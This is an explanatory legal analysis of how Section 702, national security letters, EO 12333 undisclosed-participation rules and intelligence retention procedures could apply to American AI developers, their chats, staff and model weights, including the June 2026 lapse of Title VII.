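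A company that carries messages between its users can receive a directive, and so can an AI developer's cloud provider. A company that only lets people talk to a model has a reasonable argument that the old categories don't cover it, but a weak argument that the new ones don't. Neither the FISA Court nor the government has publicly settled the question.

### What a directive reaches

| Material | Can Section 702 reach it? |
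|---|---|
| Chats of a foreigner abroad | Yes, if he is a proper target |
| Files he uploaded | Yes |
| A custom model he trained on the company's servers | Arguable |
| Chats of an American, or of a foreigner in California | Not by targeting them |
| The developer's own weights, training logs and safety tests | No |
| Messages of the developer's staff in California | Not by targeting them; only if they write to a target |
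| Messages of a British employee in London | Only if she is a proper target herself |

Section 702 lets the government collect information only by targeting a foreigner abroad, and the developer's model weights are not information that such a person sent, received or stored. A directive can demand facilities and technical help as well as data, but only for the collection it authorises. It might require engineers to write software that copies a target's chats as they arrive. I doubt that it could require them to make the chatbot coax secrets out of the target, since that goes well beyond helping to collect what the target writes.

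A custom model is a harder case. If the ministry official trained one on his own documents, its weights derive partly from those documents, and the government could argue that the weights are stored data like any other file in his account. The company would answer that the weights come mostly from its own model.

Section 702 also defines foreign intelligence more narrowly than Executive Order 12333 does. Unless it relates to a listed threat such as terrorism, sabotage or spying, the information has to concern a foreign power or territory and relate to American defence, security or foreign affairs. The order's definition covers the German student's questions about her thesis, but FISA's would not.

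To get material that Section 702 does not cover, the FBI has to use other powers, such as a criminal search warrant or an individual FISA order.

### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and in 2024 renewed it for only two years. The main dispute since then has been whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages.

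In April 2026 Republicans who wanted more privacy protection helped defeat a five-year renewal and an 18-month one. The House then passed a three-year renewal 235 to 191, but the Senate would not accept the ban on a central bank digital currency that House leaders had attached to it. Congress settled for a second short extension, which the House passed 261 to 111, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the three-year bill.

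President Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to extend it with him about to take over. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The power expired the next day.

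Collection continued because the FISA Court had approved the programme in March for a year, and transition rules from 2008 keep existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until they expire. The expiry date usually given is 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the companies also keep their immunity, and that the court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

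In 2008 the FISA Court held that a directive to Yahoo, and the court's power to enforce it, had survived the expiry of an earlier law with similar transition rules. So Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was not quite right when he warned before the lapse that this theory had "never been tested in court". The appeals panel upheld the result in the Yahoo case without discussing the law's expiry, so a company could still raise the issue.

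It is less clear whether the government can serve a directive on a company that had none in June. On one reading, the transition rules preserve only the directives that already existed. On another, the court's yearly approval is still in force and lets the government issue new ones. Some AI companies have grown very quickly this year, and one that received its first directive in October would have good reason to ask the court which reading is right.

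The lapse has had little visible effect so far. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that it had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He argued that Congress should still act soon in case companies stop complying, a possibility some telecoms carriers had raised in the spring.

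### Where renewal stands

Supporters want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets on 3 January, because Democrats will then control both chambers and will probably demand more reforms. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Himes has urged the administration to secure the renewal before January. Ron Wyden, the senator who has fought hardest for a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

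By early December nobody had publicly settled whether the defence bill would include it. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some senior lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades, because of separate disputes over the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget. Negotiators were considering combining the bill with one to fund the government after 11 December.

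A coalition of 27 groups has asked congressional leaders to keep surveillance provisions out of the defence bill. If they were included, members who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole bill. For AI companies, the dispute over the definition of a provider may matter just as much. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow that definition and require warrants, while a House bill would extend the old law without changes.

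The Congressional Research Service expects that if Congress does nothing, the government will need an individual FISA order for each target once the court's approval expires. The government could not get orders for many of its current targets, because it could not show that they were foreign powers or their agents. Goitein argues that the approval could last longer because when the government files new certifications, the old ones stay in force until the court rules. But that rule was part of Section 702, and it is unclear whether the government can file new certifications under a section that no longer exists.

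In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could direct the NSA to collect more abroad, but it could not restore the government's power over companies at home or lift the Stored Communications Act's ban on companies volunteering their customers' chats.

### National security letters and business records

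The FBI has two other ways to demand records for intelligence purposes, and neither is much use against an AI company.

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval, but only for information relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. It uses one kind of letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications company. Other kinds go to banks and credit agencies. The FBI sent about 8,900 to 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, according to ODNI, and each letter can contain several requests.

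The FBI could use a national security letter to learn who opened a chatbot account, but not to obtain the prompts or anything else a user wrote. The FBI and communication companies have disagreed for years over how far "electronic communication transactional records" extend beyond basic facts about a customer. For a chatbot company, the phrase might cover records of when someone used the service.

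The statute for these letters applies only to a "wire or electronic communication service provider". Congress did not extend it to storage and computing services, and the 2024 expansion of Section 702 does not affect it. An AI company that offers no messaging between users therefore has a better argument against a letter than against a directive. It might still not contest a letter, because the FBI could get the same facts with a grand jury subpoena in a criminal case.

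Most letters forbid the company to tell the customer. The company can ask a court to lift the ban, and the FBI must review it later. The phone company CREDO and the internet company Cloudflare challenged the rules on free speech grounds, but a federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld them in 2017.

The business-records power in FISA used to be much stronger. After the September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA Court for "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence investigation. That could have included a developer's badge records, server logs or hard drives. This version expired in March 2020, but it still applies to investigations and offences that began before then.

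For newer cases the FBI has only the 1998 version, which covers airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, but not AI developers. The FBI must also give specific facts suggesting that the records concern a foreign power or its agent. It would be hard to argue that a developer's data centre is a storage facility, because the statute refers to a "physical" one and Congress plainly did not have chat logs in mind.

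Suppose a foreign service first tries to bribe an engineer in 2027, and the FBI investigates that year. The FBI could use this power to learn which hotel the recruiter stayed in and which car he rented, but not which files the engineer opened at work. If the scheme had begun in 2019, the older version would let the FBI ask for that information as well. The FISA Court issued only three business-records orders in 2025, and ODNI has found none under the version for newer cases.

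### What companies may publish

Companies that receive directives or national security letters may publish only rough figures, in one of the formats set out in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A company that reports every six months can give the total of all its national security demands in bands of 250, so a company that received one demand and a company that received 249 both publish "0–249". A company that reports once a year, after a longer delay, can use bands of 100.

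The more detailed formats separate letters from FISA demands, but they use wider bands. They also require a company to leave its first FISA order or directive for a new product out of its reports for 540 days. Because chatbots are recent, this rule could hide the first demands on one, although a new version of an existing chatbot would not start another 540-day delay.

A figure for Google or Microsoft covers demands involving email and file storage as well as AI products, so nobody outside the company and the government can tell how many concerned AI chats. The national totals do not show this either, because they do not name companies.

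### Intercepting traffic outside the United States

The NSA can use a directive to compel an American company to hand over its users' communications. It can also tap the company's traffic abroad, without a directive and without telling the company.

In October 2013 The Washington Post described a programme called MUSCULAR, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to carry data between their own data centres around the world. An unnamed telecoms company provided secret access to a cable or switch outside the United States. In 30 days ending in January 2013, the programme sent more than 181 million new records to the NSA's headquarters, including the contents of messages and details such as who had sent them.

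Google encrypted the connection between a user and its website, but at the time it did not encrypt all the traffic between its own data centres. An NSA drawing of Google's network marked the place where the encryption ended with an arrow and a smiling face. The agency could already obtain data from Google and Yahoo accounts through Section 702, but it had to name its targets. It could instead copy streams of data from the cable and sort them later.

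This was possible because FISA's definition of electronic surveillance depends heavily on location. If the NSA taps a cable abroad, the definition generally doesn't apply unless the agency is targeting a particular, known US person who is in the United States. Executive Order 12333 governs the collection instead. No court approves it in advance, and the company receives no order that it could challenge.

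The NSA denied using the order to get around FISA, and denied collecting vast quantities of Americans' data in this way. It said that procedures approved by the Attorney General protected Americans whose messages it did collect. Those procedures mostly control what happens after collection. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links without waiting for the legal question to be settled.

The same thing could happen to an AI developer with data centres in Oregon and Norway. Companies copy data between sites for speed and safety, so an American's chat from Ohio might pass through Norway without her knowing. If the NSA tapped the link to collect foreign users' chats, it could collect hers too. It could not lawfully set out to collect hers without meeting the rules for targeting a US person.

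The weights might cross the same link. The NSA would have no good reason to take them, because a Californian company's model is not foreign intelligence. But the order's ban on collecting foreign intelligence to learn about a US person's domestic activities applies only to collection inside the United States. Abroad, the company has to rely for protection on the limits of the NSA's mission, the Attorney General procedures and the Fourth Amendment. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that searches of Americans abroad must be reasonable but do not need a warrant.

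President Biden's 2022 order allows bulk collection only for a few purposes, including countering terrorism, spying and cyber attacks, and adds privacy rules that also cover foreigners. A later President can revoke it. Encryption protects the company's traffic on the cable more dependably, but it doesn't help if someone can get into the Norwegian data centre, where the computers have to decrypt chats to run the model.

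Moving data abroad also offers little protection from American demands. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company that receives a valid warrant for a customer's data usually has to produce it even if the server is in Norway. The developer would then be exposed to the warrant in California, interception at sea, and whatever Norwegian law allows Norway's own agencies to do.

### Americans who travel

Until June 2026, an American employee who went abroad kept much of FISA's protection. Under Title VII, which contained Section 702, protection for targets overseas depended mainly on their nationality rather than on where the agency did the collecting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2023). Two other sections covered US persons abroad, Section 703 for collection inside the United States and Section 704 for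 collection outside it. Both required a court to find probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, officer, or employee.

Public argument about the lapse has focused on Section 702, but all of Title VII expired. If the engineer had flown to Lisbon to meet a recruiter in May 2026, the NSA would have needed a court order under Section 704 to tap her phone there for foreign intelligence. These orders last at most 90 days, so any in force in June had expired by mid-September. A tap carried out wholly abroad now appears to need only the Attorney General's approval under section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333.

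The standard of proof is almost the same, but no judge checks whether the government has met it. This was the law before 2008, when Congress decided it was inadequate. To collect her messages from a company in California instead, the NSA would normally still need a court order under the older parts of FISA.

The lapse has therefore removed a protection for Americans immediately, but the power to collect from foreigners continues until March. Renewing Title VII as it stood would restore both.

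### How Yahoo resisted

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government send companies directives without an individual order for each target. Yahoo received directives later that year and refused to obey, arguing that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for its customers' communications. The government asked the FISA Court to compel Yahoo to comply.

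The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008 and would not let it hold back the data while it appealed. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. After ten weeks, the total would have been about $1.8 billion. Yahoo began to comply in May.

Yahoo lost the appeal in August. The Court of Review agreed, over the government's objection, that the company could argue on behalf of its customers. But it held that the government needed no warrant to gather foreign intelligence from foreign powers or their agents whom it reasonably believed to be abroad. The Supreme Court had left that question open in *Keith* in 1972. The judges then found the surveillance reasonable, partly because the government had limited its targets and had rules for handling Americans' information.

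Yahoo fought much of the case without seeing the evidence, because the government gave the judges classified material that Yahoo's lawyers could not read. When the Court of Review published its opinion in January 2009, it blacked out the company's name. Yahoo could not tell its customers that it had fought the case on their behalf. The public learned the size of the threatened fine only in 2014, when the government released about 1,500 pages from the case.

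A company that objects to a Section 702 directive today can similarly petition the FISA Court. A judge must review the petition initially within five days and, if the objection is not frivolous, normally decide it within 30. The company can then appeal to the Court of Review and ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the company refuses to comply without petitioning, the government can seek an order compelling it to and, if it disobeys the order, a finding of contempt.

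Yahoo lost when it made a constitutional argument on behalf of its customers, but the data-centre company won in 2022 by arguing more narrowly that the statute did not cover it. An AI company would probably do best to start with that argument too, though Congress has since made it much harder to win. The company could also argue that its directive was no longer in force or demanded more than the statute allowed.

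A company can reduce what it has to hand over by keeping less. When a grand jury demanded a user's data from the messaging service Signal in October, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A chatbot company can't easily follow Signal's approach, because the model normally has to read a prompt to answer it. The company can delete old chats quickly, but a directive could still require it to copy a target's new ones as they come in.

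## Sources and undisclosed staff inside a company

When an agency makes a request or gets a court order, at least one person at the company learns that the government is interested. To avoid this, the agency can recruit an employee to report to it secretly, or have one of its officers take a job there without revealing whom she works for. The Constitution does little to prevent either. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect people who confide in someone they wrongly trust, so an agency generally needs no warrant to use an informant. Most of the limits come from Order 12333 and the procedures under it.

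### The rule on undisclosed participation

Section 2.9 of *Executive Order 12333* forbids anyone acting for an intelligence agency to join or take part in an organisation in the United States without disclosing the connection to that organisation's "appropriate officials". An agency can make an exception without a judge's agreement, but only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only if the agency's head or a designated official decides that the secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose. The CIA's *Procedures Relating to Undisclosed Participation in Domestic Organizations* (1979) implemented a similar section of an earlier order by President Carter.

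Section 2.9 applies to anyone acting for an agency, including staff, contractors and informants. It protects any organisation in the United States, including the San Francisco office of a foreign company, but not an American developer's London subsidiary.

The order does not define "appropriate officials", but the CIA's procedures require disclosure to an official who can act for the organisation "in relation to the activity in question". If a CIA officer were joining a developer's safety team, telling the executive who runs the team would probably be enough, but telling a friendly engineer would not. The rest of the team would not have to know, so an officer can be legally "disclosed" while nearly all her colleagues think she is an ordinary hire.

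Section 2.9 also forbids undisclosed participation "for the purpose of influencing the activity of the organization or its members", with two exceptions. The first is for the FBI in the course of a lawful investigation, and the second is for an organisation that consists mainly of people who are not US persons and that the agency reasonably believes is acting for a foreign power. A Californian developer might conceivably count as consisting mainly of non-US persons if most of its engineers were on work visas, but employing them would not by itself make it reasonable to believe that the developer was acting for a foreign power.

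### The CIA's approval ladder

The current rules are in the CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities*, which took effect in March 2017. The more an officer's secrecy could deceive a private organisation, the more senior the official who must approve it.

| What someone acting for the CIA does without revealing it | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Attends a public AI conference, or signs up for a public website, that does not ask about affiliation | Nobody, under these rules |
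| Attends a public event that does ask, or takes a course to improve professional skills | A supervisor |
| Goes to a private trade association's meeting solely to maintain a cover story | The head of one of two CIA divisions |
| Joins an international organisation, or one whose responsible officials are foreigners or have risky foreign ties | The Deputy Director for Operations, plus a division head for each person who joins |
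| Asks a company's employee to help with intelligence work, without telling the company's officials | The Deputy Director of the CIA, plus a division head for each person who asks |
| Joins an organisation in any other circumstances, such as by taking a job at an American company | The Director, with the General Counsel's agreement, case by case |
| Joins to influence the organisation | Barred, unless it meets the foreign-power test; then the Director, with the General Counsel's agreement |

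The rules on websites would presumably let a CIA officer open an ordinary chatbot account if she used the same sign-up page as everyone else and the service did not ask where she worked. The rules do not apply if she goes to an AI meet-up on her own initiative, at her own expense and for her own benefit.

The rule on foreign officials could matter a great deal at an AI company. If the executives who would normally approve an officer's presence are not US persons, the Deputy Director for Operations can approve the organisation for up to three years without referring the case to the Director. The same applies if they are Americans whose foreign relationships would make approaching them a serious security risk. A company could therefore get less protection because its head of research is a Canadian on a work visa, even though the company itself is a US person.

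An officer approved to join a company may collect only public or volunteered information about US persons unless she gets further permission. An answer to a question counts as volunteered, but information someone gathers at the officer's request does not. For example, she may collect a colleague's reply when she asks him over lunch what he is working on, but she needs more approvals to ask him to find out what the next team is working on and report back.

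The CIA interpreted the ban on influence strictly in a guide to the rules. An undisclosed officer could not propose a new policy, suggest a new course of action or try to persuade members to change an established practice. This would make many jobs at an AI developer very hard to do. A safety researcher, for example, is supposed to recommend new tests and argue for delaying a model that fails them. The order bars participation only "for the purpose of" influence, so a lawyer could argue that advice given as part of the job is incidental, but the CIA's guide leaves little room for that argument.

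### The NSA's and the FBI's versions

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and follows its Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016. Procedure 10 lets staff attend public events without special approval, but requires more senior approval for activities such as secret counterintelligence work. Unlike the CIA's rules, it bars staff inside the United States from secretly taking part in an organisation to collect foreign intelligence from or about a US person, or to assess a US person as a possible source. As with the CIA, the ban on influence has only the foreign-power exception.

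According to an FBI training presentation, the bureau also needed the Attorney General's approval for its policy on undisclosed participation, but that policy is much more permissive. The Intercept's *Hidden Loopholes Allow FBI Agents to Infiltrate Political and Religious Groups* (2017) described rules the bureau had previously censored, which treat political, religious, media and academic groups as "sensitive" and businesses as "non-sensitive". A supervisor must approve an agent's secret participation in a business, but an informant needs no extra approval. The division's chief lawyer becomes involved if the agent or informant will influence what the business does. An AI developer therefore gets less protection under these rules than a university laboratory doing similar research.

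Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Washington Times (2023) that FBI informants may try to influence the civil society groups they join, on their own initiative or at the bureau's direction. The order allows the FBI to do this only during a "lawful investigation", but it does not define that term. If an assessment counts as a lawful investigation, the FBI could try to influence a company from within before it had any facts suggesting a crime or a foreign threat.

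### A conversation, a source, a secret hire and a board member

Suppose an engineer returns to San Francisco from a conference in Singapore. A CIA officer calls, says they work for the agency, and asks her what the Chinese researchers at the conference were discussing. This is a voluntary interview, so she can refuse. Section 2.9 does not apply because the officer has not joined her company. She can describe what she saw, but she cannot consent on her employer's behalf to the CIA collecting its unpublished training plans.

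Such interviews are an old practice. Time's *Business Travel* described an internet executive who agreed during the dot-com boom to tell the CIA about a trip abroad. He saw this as loyalty to his country but worried that his prospective foreign partners would find out. The request fell under the CIA's National Resources Division, which operates entirely inside the United States and may ask Americans to volunteer information but may not spy on them.

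In 1975 the Rockefeller Commission examined the CIA division that then handled these contacts. It found that the division generally stuck to foreign matters, but had several times passed information about American citizens' activities to other parts of the CIA. The CIA checked its records for people's names before discussing classified matters with them or starting a longer relationship. If it found something unfavourable, it might end the contact, but it kept a copy of the report in the person's file.

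The engineer becomes something closer to a source if the officer asks her to do more than talk about what she heard, such as going back next month to find out who supplies the chips. The CIA's Deputy Director must approve if the officer wants her help as an employee of the company without its management knowing. The FBI faces fewer obstacles to recruiting informants in the United States. The two agencies may also share a source. The CIA's guide gives the example of someone who provides foreign intelligence to the FBI in the United States and continues the relationship with the CIA when travelling overseas.

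An officer hired under cover is a different case because she already works for the agency when the company hires her. She may have a real doctorate and do real work, but the company has not agreed to employ an intelligence officer. The CIA's Director would normally have to approve the arrangement personally.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, ran the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. *网络人才迁移* (2026), a Chinese work by 样本外 on the careers of American cyber officials, treats his move within four months as an example of the revolving door between the agency and the company. Section 2.9 did not restrict the appointment because OpenAI knew who he was and he no longer worked for the NSA.

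The rules on undisclosed participation would apply if the NSA asked Paul Nakasone, its former director, to report secretly on OpenAI's board meetings. He would then be acting on the agency's behalf, and telling OpenAI that he used to run the NSA would not disclose that he was working for it again. Nothing public suggests that this has happened. His appointment to the board may still make cooperation with the agency easier, or make users suspicious, but the rules do not address that kind of influence.

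### Asking someone else to do it

Section 2.12 of Order 12333 bars agencies from requesting or joining in what the order forbids, which largely prevents them from using outsiders to avoid these limits. The CIA may not pay a recruitment firm or ask a British service to place a secret informant at a developer without the approvals it would need to place one itself.

The CIA's procedures extend this rule to "substantial participation", which includes supplying equipment, money or other help for a particular activity. The CIA therefore could not avoid the rule by lending a foreign service recording devices without explicitly asking it to use them.

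However, section 2.12 does not stop one American agency from asking another to use the second agency's lawful powers. If the CIA wants someone followed in San Francisco, it can ask the FBI to do it. The CIA's rules require a formal written request that identifies the target and explains why the FBI should do the work. The FBI needs its own legal grounds to act. That requirement is a useful safeguard only if the FBI examines the request properly and does not treat the CIA's interest as sufficient reason.

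Section 2.12 also applies only to participation and requests. If a foreign service took documents from an American developer without being asked and offered them to the CIA, the section would not clearly prevent the CIA from accepting them, though the rules on keeping information about US persons would still apply. If the CIA then asked for the next month's documents, it would be making a request, which the section covers.

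### An officer on the safety team

An agency might want to place an officer on an American AI developer's safety team without telling the company. The officer would see the results of tests on unreleased models, talk to the researchers and have access to their internal documents. The agency might be trying to catch someone passing test results to a foreign intelligence service, or it might just want to know how dangerous the next model is.

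**The FBI** could do this to catch the suspected spy. Agents would first have to open a preliminary investigation into the leak. A supervisor would have to approve the officer's participation, and the bureau's other rules on undercover work would apply. The officer could try to influence her colleagues, for example by persuading the team to move a file to where agents could see who opened it. The FBI would probably find it easier to recruit an existing member of the team, who would not have to pass the developer's technical interviews.

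The FBI would have a much weaker justification if it only wanted to know what the model could do. An American model's abilities are not foreign intelligence, and building a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime or a foreign threat, so the FBI could not rely on its investigative exception without something else to investigate.

**The NSA** would fail at an earlier step, because its mission under Order 12333 is to collect signals intelligence, and an employee who reads documents at her desk is not collecting signals. If she copied colleagues' private messages or planted a device, the rules on surveillance and searches would apply. Procedure 10 would also bar her from secretly participating in the company to collect foreign intelligence about it. The NSA might claim a counterintelligence purpose if it suspected a foreign spy, but it would have to coordinate with the FBI, which has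 clearer authority to run the operation itself.

**The CIA** has a human intelligence mission, so whether it could place the officer at the developer depends on the purpose. It could not do so to learn how the developer tests its models, which is a domestic activity under section 2.3, or to check researchers' loyalty, which would be an internal security function.

If the CIA was pursuing the foreign service behind the leak, its Director could in theory approve the placement with the General Counsel's agreement. The CIA would have to coordinate with the FBI and show that secrecy was essential, which would be difficult if the FBI could do the same job. The officer could not try to influence the team, so she could not recommend anything in safety meetings, and her manager would soon question her role.

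If the agency told the executive in charge of the team, section 2.9, including its ban on influence, would no longer apply, but the limits on each agency's mission still would.

### Whether it has happened

No public evidence shows that a US intelligence agency has placed an undisclosed officer or recruited a secret source inside an American AI developer. The CIA has procedures for undisclosed participation in American organisations, but their existence doesn't show that it has used them at an AI company. The agency's *Statement on the Release of the Central Intelligence Agency's Updated Executive Order* (2017) says that its officers "generally disclose their affiliation" when they deal with American organisations.

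The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a successful placement would be secret. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has described official reports with dozens of blacked-out pages under a heading about the CIA's activities within the United States. The group takes this as a sign that the agency does a significant amount of intelligence work at home. That is plausible, but voluntary interviews and cover arrangements could account for many of the pages.

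## Keeping, searching and sharing the information, and who checks

Once an agency has lawfully obtained information from an AI company, its Attorney General procedures determine how long it may keep the information, who may search it and who else may see it. These procedures apply whether the company volunteered the information or a secret source supplied it. For communications collected under FISA, agencies follow further rules that the FISA Court approves.

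### One transcript at the NSA

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that is good at hacking, tests whether Heron can break into a network. During the test, Heron finds the name and old password of one of the developer's engineers, an American citizen, and tries to log in as her. The developer sends the NSA a transcript of the test and forgets to remove her name.

The NSA handles the transcript under Manual 5240.01, the same Defense Department rules that govern its undisclosed staff. A later department directive, *DoDD 5240.01* (2024), still requires the department's intelligence staff to follow the manual.

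Under the manual, the transcript counts as collected as soon as the NSA receives it, even if nobody opens the file. A Department of Defense fact sheet (2016) explains that the previous rules gave an agency only 90 days to decide whether to keep information, but let the agency hold it for longer before anyone evaluated it for use. The current rules start the decision period earlier and make it much longer.

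An agency employee who looks at information stored outside the agency does not collect it, as long as they do not copy, save or use it. A developer worried about its engineers' privacy could therefore let NSA staff read transcripts on the developer's computers. This exception would no longer apply if the NSA staff wrote an engineer's name in a report.

The NSA also needs a reason to have her name. The manual requires the information to serve a mission and to fit a category, much like those listed in section 2.3 of Order 12333. The developer agreed to share information about itself, but the engineer did not agree to anything, and her name isn't needed to test Heron's hacking ability. The easiest solution is for the developer to replace her name with "Employee A" before sending the file.

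If the name gets through, the NSA has to evaluate the transcript and decide whether it may keep the name permanently. The deadline depends on how the agency obtained the information.

| How the agency got the information | Time allowed for evaluation |
|---|---|
| Someone volunteered information about a US person | Promptly, but up to 5 years if necessary |
| The agency set out to collect information about a US person | Promptly, but up to 5 years if necessary |
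| The agency was collecting information about someone in the United States and picked up a US person's details by chance | Up to 5 years |
| The agency was collecting information about someone abroad and picked up a US person's details by chance | Up to 25 years |
| A collection needed special approval because of its size or sensitivity | Up to 5 years |

The head of the agency or a delegate can extend the retention period by up to five years. If the information is encrypted, the retention period starts only when the agency can read it.

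The Heron transcript falls under the five-year limit because the developer volunteered it. If the Defense Intelligence Agency instead bought a hacker's laptop abroad and found a stolen copy of the transcript on it, the agency could hold the engineer's name for up to 25 years before deciding whether it needed the name. The CIA's 2017 procedures also use periods of five and 25 years, with the shorter one for more sensitive material.

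A 2014 statute generally bars agencies from keeping private communications for more than five years if they acquired them without any participant's consent, but it has broad exceptions, including for foreign intelligence and encrypted messages. The NSA also has separate rules for the signals it intercepts.

At the end of the period, the agency must delete information about US persons from its computer systems unless the information qualifies for permanent retention. The engineer's name might qualify if a foreign intelligence service turned out to have been using her account to give Heron instructions. Her name would then be counterintelligence information because it would help the NSA understand the service's operation.

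An analyst does not need a warrant to search the NSA's files for the engineer's name. The search must serve the agency's mission and be as narrow as practicable. The agency must have written procedures for recording the reason for any search for a US person in files that nobody has evaluated. An analyst could search for the engineer to follow up a report that a foreign intelligence service has approached her, but may not search for a neighbour out of curiosity.

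The rules allow fairly broad sharing. The NSA can give the transcript to another intelligence agency so that agency can judge whether the transcript is relevant to its work. The NSA can also share it with a police force or government department that needs it for a lawful task and, under more conditions, with a foreign government. It should leave out the engineer's name if the recipient can understand the information without it.

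A recipient who needs a hidden name can ask for it, which officials call unmasking. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) noted that officials often unmask names to warn victims of hacking. If the NSA reported that a foreign service was attacking "a US AI company", the FBI would have to learn the company's name before it could warn the company.

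If the engineer were on a work visa, her name would not count as information about a US person. The company's name would, so the manual would still protect the company in the same file.

### The company's secrets

A transcript may contain details that matter more to the developer than an engineer's name, such as how it trained Heron or which safeguards failed. The Attorney General procedures treat these details as information about a US person, but they were not written to address commercial rivalry.

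The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, is more useful here because it covers a company's processes and operations as well as its trade secrets. A federal employee who discloses them without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be fired.

The Act has several gaps. It punishes disclosure, so it would not stop the NSA from using what it learned about Heron to improve its own model. It covers federal employees, but generally not the staff of the private contractors who do much of the government's technical work. The NSA can also pass the transcript to another agency if the law allows it. The confidentiality terms under Executive Order 14409 can fill some of these gaps, so a developer has reason to negotiate them carefully.

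In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Act, which only prosecutors can enforce, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's information. Chrysler was trying to stop a release under the Freedom of Information Act, which a competitor might use to request the Heron transcript. That law exempts trade secrets, confidential business information and properly classified material, so the request would probably fail.

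The company might also get compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, and that the government may have to pay if it discloses or uses one after promising by law to keep it confidential. Compensation would do little to make up for the loss if every competitor had learned the secret.

### Buying a model and training one

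Agencies also acquire AI models, and it is unclear how rules written for files apply to them. A large commercial model is trained on text that contains the names of millions of Americans. If buying the model counted as collecting that text, the NSA would have to evaluate all of it.

The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in November 2024, generally does not treat acquiring a model as collecting its training data. Acquiring a model might count as collection if the agency could access the data in its original form, for example by reverse engineering the model, and had the authority and intention to do so.

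The guidance sets different rules for an agency that uses its own files to fine-tune or augment a model. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. Augmentation connects the model to a database or tool and leaves the weights unchanged. If either involves information covered by the Attorney General procedures, the agency must follow those procedures, including the relevant rules on searching, keeping and sharing. It should also consult the Justice Department and the Director's office before using anything obtained under FISA.

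Prompting a chatbot can also count as collection. If an analyst asks a chatbot, even a free public one, about the engineer and it produces facts the agency does not already hold, the agency has presumptively collected those facts once the analyst copies, saves or uses the answer. If the agency has fine-tuned the model on files collected under Order 12333, the order's search rules also apply to the prompts.

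So the NSA could buy access to Heron without having to consider who appears in its training data. If it then fine-tuned Heron on a thousand test transcripts, it would have to check that it could use the engineer's name for that purpose. It could not share the fine-tuned model with the CIA under the guidance alone, because sharing needs separate legal consideration.

The guidance was meant to be temporary, with a review every six months. It cites an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the U.S. Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* page still listed the guidance in July 2026.

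### Do model weights hold information?

Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that the guidance is right about purchases but not about fine-tuning. The procedures are written for separate records that an agency can find, share or delete one at a time. Training turns records into adjustments spread over billions of weights, so Feldman thinks the rules no longer make sense there.

Retention is his clearest example. Suppose the NSA fine-tunes a model on a million documents and later has to delete one of them. It can delete the document, but the only reliable way to remove its influence from the weights is to retrain the model, so the agency might have to discard the whole model.

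He sees similar problems with sharing. Someone using the model might need permission to see every document it was trained on, even if it never repeated any of them, and an agency can't share part of a model the way it can share a few pages of a report. Prompting a model also differs from searching records, because the model generates text rather than retrieving a record.

Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to respond by discouraging fine-tuning altogether. Agencies would then depend on commercial models they cannot properly inspect, or on augmentation, which keeps the documents in a separate database but may work less well. He proposes exempting a model if the agency can show that it does not memorise or reveal personal information, and rewriting the procedures to distinguish storing a document from training a model on it.

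The main problem with his argument is that models sometimes do store text. Feldman accepts this, especially for passages that are repeated or unusual. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data, some of which appeared in only one document. The passages included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and for those people the difference between a database and a model would have mattered little.

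Feldman answers that developers can limit memorisation by adding noise during training, filtering a model's answers and hiring testers to try to extract personal details. These methods would help, though he admits none is perfect. Filtering the answers also leaves the information in the weights, where someone with direct access to the model could look for it without the filter.

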